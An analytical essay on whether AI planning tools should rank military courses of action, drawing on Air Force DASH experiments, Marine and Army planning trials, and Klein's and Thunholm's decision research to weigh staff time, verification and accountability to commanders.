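χ² = Σ (observed − 10)² / 10

If 20 teams ranked the COAs in the order they appeared on the page and each of the other patterns appeared eight times, the total would be 10 + 5 × 0.4 = 12. A total above 11.07 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so this result would suggest that page order influenced some teams' rankings.

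To test length, the headquarters would write a long and a short version of each COA. Each team would get one long version and two short ones, with the long COA chosen at random. If length had no effect, about 20 teams would again recommend the long one. The extra text should add no new facts, or the effect of length could not be separated from the effect of content. A separate round could add true but minor facts to test whether the number of claims matters.

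Wording can be tested the same way, with one COA in firm language and two in cautious language. The stated probabilities must stay the same so that the versions differ only in wording. The headquarters could test position, length and wording on the same sixty teams by assigning each randomly and independently. But with three counts, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Requiring a count of at least 29 instead of 28 would bring that risk back to roughly 5 percent.

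## Who makes the recommendation when the tool does not, and at what cost

A planning tool whose layout favors no course of action (COA) would still leave the brigade without a recommendation. If it returns three unranked COAs, the officers must war-game all of them, settle any disagreement over fuel, put one COA first and write down reasons they can defend when the commander questions them.

Every hour the brigade staff spends war-gaming leaves the battalions an hour less to prepare. U.S. Army headquarters try to use no more than a third of the time before an operation and leave the rest to subordinate units. If the crossing is 24 hours away, the brigade has eight hours. Testing three courses of action (COAs) against two enemy plans requires six war games, which would take four hours at an assumed 40 minutes each. A staff that trusted a ranked list and gamed only the first COA would finish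 in 80 minutes, but it would know little about the other two, and the commander might want one of them.

### Splitting the output

Under one proposal, the tool gives the staff an unranked set of courses of action and the staff recommends one to the commander, much as the planners at U.S. Forces Japan turned competing framings into definite advice.

The split preserves most of the purposes of a recommendation. The commander still gets a short summary with reasons, from named officers who had to settle their differences to write it. Those officers, rather than software, judge how many casualties an hour is worth, which gives them the practice in weighing lives against time that French and Lindsay want them to have.

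It is also easy to get around. If the tool contains a language model, an officer can type "Which of these would you pick?" and have an answer in seconds. Officers who are short of time have the strongest reason to ask and the least chance to check the reply. If each of six staff officers independently has a 20 percent chance of asking, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

A private answer is worse than a ranking everyone can see. The officer who asked may argue for B as if the idea were her own, and her colleagues will treat her opinion as independent. If designers made the tool refuse to answer, she could ask another model, and nobody would have a record of it.

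A commander with access to the tool can bypass the staff. American joint doctrine in 2011 expected commanders to do their own analysis before replying to the staff. A commander who asks the tool the night before which COA it ranks first has replaced that analysis with the machine's. If the operations officer asked the same model, B will seem to have two supporters, though both may be repeating the model's choice. The commander may also come to prefer a COA before anyone has checked that the brigade has the helicopters for it.

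A ban on asking the model for a ranking is therefore hard to enforce. A more practical rule would let the model answer only after the staff has recorded its own ranking, and would require the staff to log each question and answer where all of them can read it. The rule would also have to cover the commander's account. Commanders could waive it, since the staff works for them, but the log would at least record the waiver.

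### How quickly machines produce options

The U.S. Air Force has measured some of the time that tools can save in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In the second, in July 2025, software companies had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

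That is about 300 solutions per problem, which would take an officer five hours to read at one minute each. A tool that produces this many has to filter its output, and if the filter keeps the better plans, it has already ranked them. Even checking ten COAs at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three.

The officers also had to check the software's courses of action. A general involved in the project told Breaking Defense that not all of them were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Department of War rated the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both accounts can be true if the people's plans also had flaws.

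The third experiment, in September 2025, suggests that they often do. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on broader problems, such as moving aircraft to a new base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97 percent.

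The conditions of the comparison favored the AI tools. The 97 percent figure comes from the best of several tools, and its developers had reformatted the briefing data so the software could read it, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

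High reliability also makes checking harder to sustain. If 97 percent of COAs are sound and flaws occur independently, a set of three contains at least one bad COA with probability

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09

or about one set in eleven. A staff could approve ten good sets in a row and stop looking closely before the eleventh.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the tools ranked their COAs or who compared them, although the Air Force stresses that people made the final decision. An American lieutenant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Building on a machine's draft saves time, but it could also anchor the staff to that draft.

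Fewer figures are available for workload. Air Force researchers collected workload data in the second experiment and the latest one. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), the research lead argues that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources, but that does not show how much effort remains for the person who has to choose.

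Writing courses of action may be a small part of a brigade's planning work. Saving 18 minutes on it would free less than 4 percent of an eight-hour planning window. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can execute.

### Staffs that kept the comparison

Officers who have an AI tool do not necessarily use it to compare courses of action. The Marine Corps' staff college gave a few students access to a language model in four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) found from surveys and usage records that the students relied on it mainly for mission analysis and less in later steps, and that they tended to settle questions and debate options with one another. Chapa and Cantu describe no machine ranking and give no figures for time saved.

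The students also turned to the model more often outside their own specialties. An artillery officer playing a logistics planner was much keener to use it for that role than for artillery questions. This is sensible for learning the basics of another field, but the officer most likely to ask which COA has enough fuel may be the one least able to spot a wrong answer. Chapa and Cantu want teams to bring in AI output at set checkpoints, including COA comparison, which would at least make its use visible.

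The brigade at Fort Polk offers the best evidence on planning time at this level of command. Its staff issued three complete orders, each in about 23 hours, and kept to the one-third rule, which implies it had at least 69 hours before each operation. For one order, the plans officer stood at the map and talked through a defense for 20 minutes, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft in the Army's format. The staff also sent its battalions a full warning order, an early notice of the mission, within an hour of receiving its own.

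People built the COAs by hand, so the brigade had no machine-made options to rank, and the staff still had to compare the COAs themselves. The three officers who wrote the account for the Modern War Institute judge that they worked much faster than most brigade staffs, but no second brigade did the same tasks without AI. If they are right, a staff can use the hours it saves on typing to compare COAs, which makes an unranked set much easier to manage.

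Thunderforge, the planning system for American theater commands, adds little evidence on this. DefenseScoop reported that the Defense Innovation Unit called joint planning "complex, time-consuming, and resource-intensive" when it announced the project, but there appear to be no official figures for the time Thunderforge saves. An Indo-Pacific Command official told Defense One (2025) that Pacific Sentry, which helps certify the command's units as ready for combat, was the first exercise in which the command used online AI tools. It is not clear whether Thunderforge ranked any COAs there or who compared them.

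A Swedish-led trial came closer to a direct comparison. In June 2025, three teams of officers on a master's course planned for the same scenario at a base in Norway. According to the Swedish Defence University (2025), one used NATO's method without AI, one used it with AI, and one used an alternative approach. But each method had only one team, so a difference in speed could reflect who was on the team.

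### The case against comparing several COAs

All of this assumes that comparing several COAs is worth the trouble. Gary Klein, the psychologist whose research Miller cites, doubts it. He developed the recognition-primed decision model from research on fire commanders and other people who make urgent decisions in their own field. In the model, an experienced person does the following:

1. She recognizes the situation as a familiar type, which brings a likely action to mind.
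2. She imagines carrying the action out and looks for what would go wrong.
3. If it works, she does it. If it nearly works, she changes it.
4. If it fails, she considers the next action that comes to mind.

She looks at one option at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. She never scores several options against the same criteria, which a decision matrix requires.

*A Recognitional Planning Model* (Schmitt and Klein, 1999) turned this into a method for military staffs. The commander, usually the most experienced tactician present, settles on a rough COA while still working out what the mission requires. The staff then tests it, divides it into tasks, war-games it against several enemy plans and writes the order. For the river crossing, the staff could use all six war games to test B, each time against a different enemy plan.

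Schmitt and Klein drew on years of watching American command posts, where staffs mostly ignored the official steps unless someone was checking. They also cite a study in which commanders produced better options than their staffs in a fraction of the time. They never saw a war game invalidate a course of action. They infer that flawed plans fail before they reach a war game, but the games may also have been too easy to expose flaws.

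In 2003 the Army tried the method at Fort Leavenworth with an improvised brigade staff. The participants estimated that it took at least 30 percent less time than the standard process. They never mentioned needing a tool to generate or evaluate COAs, and mostly wanted help visualizing the battlefield. The trial took place long before language models, but experienced planners may not want a tool to give them COAs at all, ranked or unranked.

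### Thunholm's experiments

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, ran controlled tests of a similar method. The Swedish Army's older procedure required staff officers to write three fairly detailed COAs, judge them against set criteria and propose one. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("A step toward a prescriptive model for military tactical decision-making"), Thunholm (2000) objected that this took too long and left too little time to understand the situation. Three plans written in advance also can't capture a battle well, because each side keeps responding to the other's moves.

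In his alternative, Planning Under Time-pressure, the commander and planners each begin by sketching whatever solutions occur to them, preferably several, in a few pencil strokes. The commander then develops one in detail. Someone who had no part in writing the plan should play the enemy, and a staff member may have the job of questioning it. If two sketches look equally good, the commander can develop both and compare them, though this causes some delay.

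*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarizes two experiments that compared this method with the traditional one. Officers decided significantly faster with the new method. On average, their plans were as good in the first experiment and better in the second. They were also more confident, which is a benefit only if their plans deserved it. Thunholm designed the method he tested, so an independent replication would be useful.

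More important for the design of planning tools, ninety percent of the participants committed themselves to a COA before the method called for a decision. If brigade staffs do the same, the comparison matrix will mainly supply reasons for a choice that many officers have already made. If a tool withholds its ranking until the formal comparison so that officers can judge for themselves, they may already have judged by then. It is safer to ask officers to record a preference when they first sketch the COAs.

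Some commanders make the choice openly by directing the staff to develop only COA B. An unranked set would then reopen a question the commander has closed, and a ranking might put the staff in the awkward position of presenting a machine's output that contradicts the commander. A tool that tests B, as Miller proposes, fits much better, though the staff still has to tell the commander if B fails the test. The tool could also sketch a few other crossings with little effort, replacing the usual throwaway alternatives.

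A commander who accepts the first COA a machine produces is not following Klein's model, even though that model also involves considering one option. In Klein's model, the first option tends to be good because it comes from years of experience. The commander does not have that reason to trust a language model's first answer.

### New problems and slow ones

The method is weakest when commanders face unfamiliar situations. Thunholm conceded in 2000 that combat is so rare that even experienced officers are seldom experts at leading it, and that their ability to recognize situations in a real battle should not be overestimated. The third DASH experiment gives this some support, since fewer than half of the options were sound when operators worked on unfamiliar problems. Comparing three plans at least gives the staff a chance to notice that its first idea was poor, even if, as defenders of single-COA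 planning can argue, inexperience damages all three.

Slow problems weaken the argument from tempo. Let g be the gain in the chance of success from choosing after a comparison, r the loss for each hour of delay, and t the hours the comparison takes. Comparing is worthwhile if

g > r × t

Suppose comparing the three crossings would take three hours and raise the chance of success by 6 percentage points. The staff should compare them if the enemy's improving defenses lower that chance by 1 point an hour, but should pick a COA immediately if they lower it by 4. A headquarters writing a campaign plan over several months loses almost nothing by waiting, and its civilian leaders may need several options anyway.

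If a good tool cut the comparison to one hour, the staff should compare even when each hour spent loses 4 points. Klein's objection would then depend only on g. If comparison adds nothing to an experienced commander's first choice, as Schmitt and Klein believe, it isn't worth doing however fast it is. Thunholm's results are consistent with that belief for tactical problems, but they don't cover campaigns or comparisons prepared with the help of software.

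### Whether the recommendation is the staff's own

A staff that forwards a tool's ranking is responsible for it even if nobody read it, because the officers chose to send it. Being responsible for the ranking does not necessarily mean they have made a recommendation of their own.

Officers routinely adopt other people's work. A captain drafts the comparison of courses of action, and the operations officer presents it. The recommendation becomes hers when she understands why B is better than C, has checked the facts that decide it, and knows what would change her mind. The commander can test this by asking, "Would you still choose B if the reserve arrived in an hour?" If she has to go back to the tool to answer, she is passing on the tool's recommendation.

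To meet this standard, she needs to know what the simulation assumed about the enemy and to have decided that the assumptions are reasonable. She does not need to repeat ten thousand simulated crossings, just as she would not repeat the engineers' calculations for a bridge. With a language model, she also has to find reasons she can verify without it, because the reasons it prints may not be the ones behind its choice.

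The Fort Polk officers would name a validator for each type of staff product so that someone is answerable. They would not let AI set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorize fires, accept risk or sign orders. But they count comparing options among the staff's supporting tasks, where they think AI belongs, so their rules might permit a tool to rank COAs if a named officer checked the ranking. They also warn that a polished paragraph can be wrong, and the same is true of a neat table of scores.

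Officers who are supposed to check automated work can end up merely signing it. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes from experience on Washington staffs and favors automating much of their work, but warns that too much automation weakens critical thinking and breaks the chain of human accountability. A validator who approves forty products a day is accountable only formally. A staff with few officers would do better to check the recommendation thoroughly and let some less important documents go out late.

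### What the commander should hear

The commander needs to know whether the staff reached its preference independently or adopted it from the tool to judge how much support it has, but the briefing slide would look the same in both cases. In the earlier example, a choice that the staff and the tool reached independently was right two-thirds of the time, while one the staff adopted from the tool was right only half the time.

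Two or three sentences would be enough to explain the recommendation to the commander: "We ranked B first before we saw the tool's ranking. Its ranking put C first because it was based on dry roads. We checked the road and the reserve's travel time ourselves, but the fuel figures came from the tool." The commander then knows which judgment came first, why the two differ and what to question. If an officer consulted the model privately, the staff should mention that too.

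The staff should give the commander its real reasons for a recommendation. If it chose B because the tool ranked it first and only then looked for arguments, it misleads the commander by citing only surprise and low losses, even if those arguments are true. The staff can admit that the idea came from the tool and still defend it, because the source of a plan doesn't make it worse.

Disclosing the tool's role could backfire. A commander who distrusts software may reject a sound COA, while another may stop asking questions on hearing that the tool's output supports the recommendation. Canter lists both reactions among the known risks of AI in staff work. Hiding the tool's role doesn't remove either risk, because commanders who know that the staff has the tool will guess at its influence. Reporting what the officers checked gives both kinds of commander a better basis for judgment than their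 attitude to machines.

A standard label would be much less useful. If every slide carries the words "prepared with AI assistance", the commander can't tell whether the staff used the tool to correct a map caption or took its choice of crossing.
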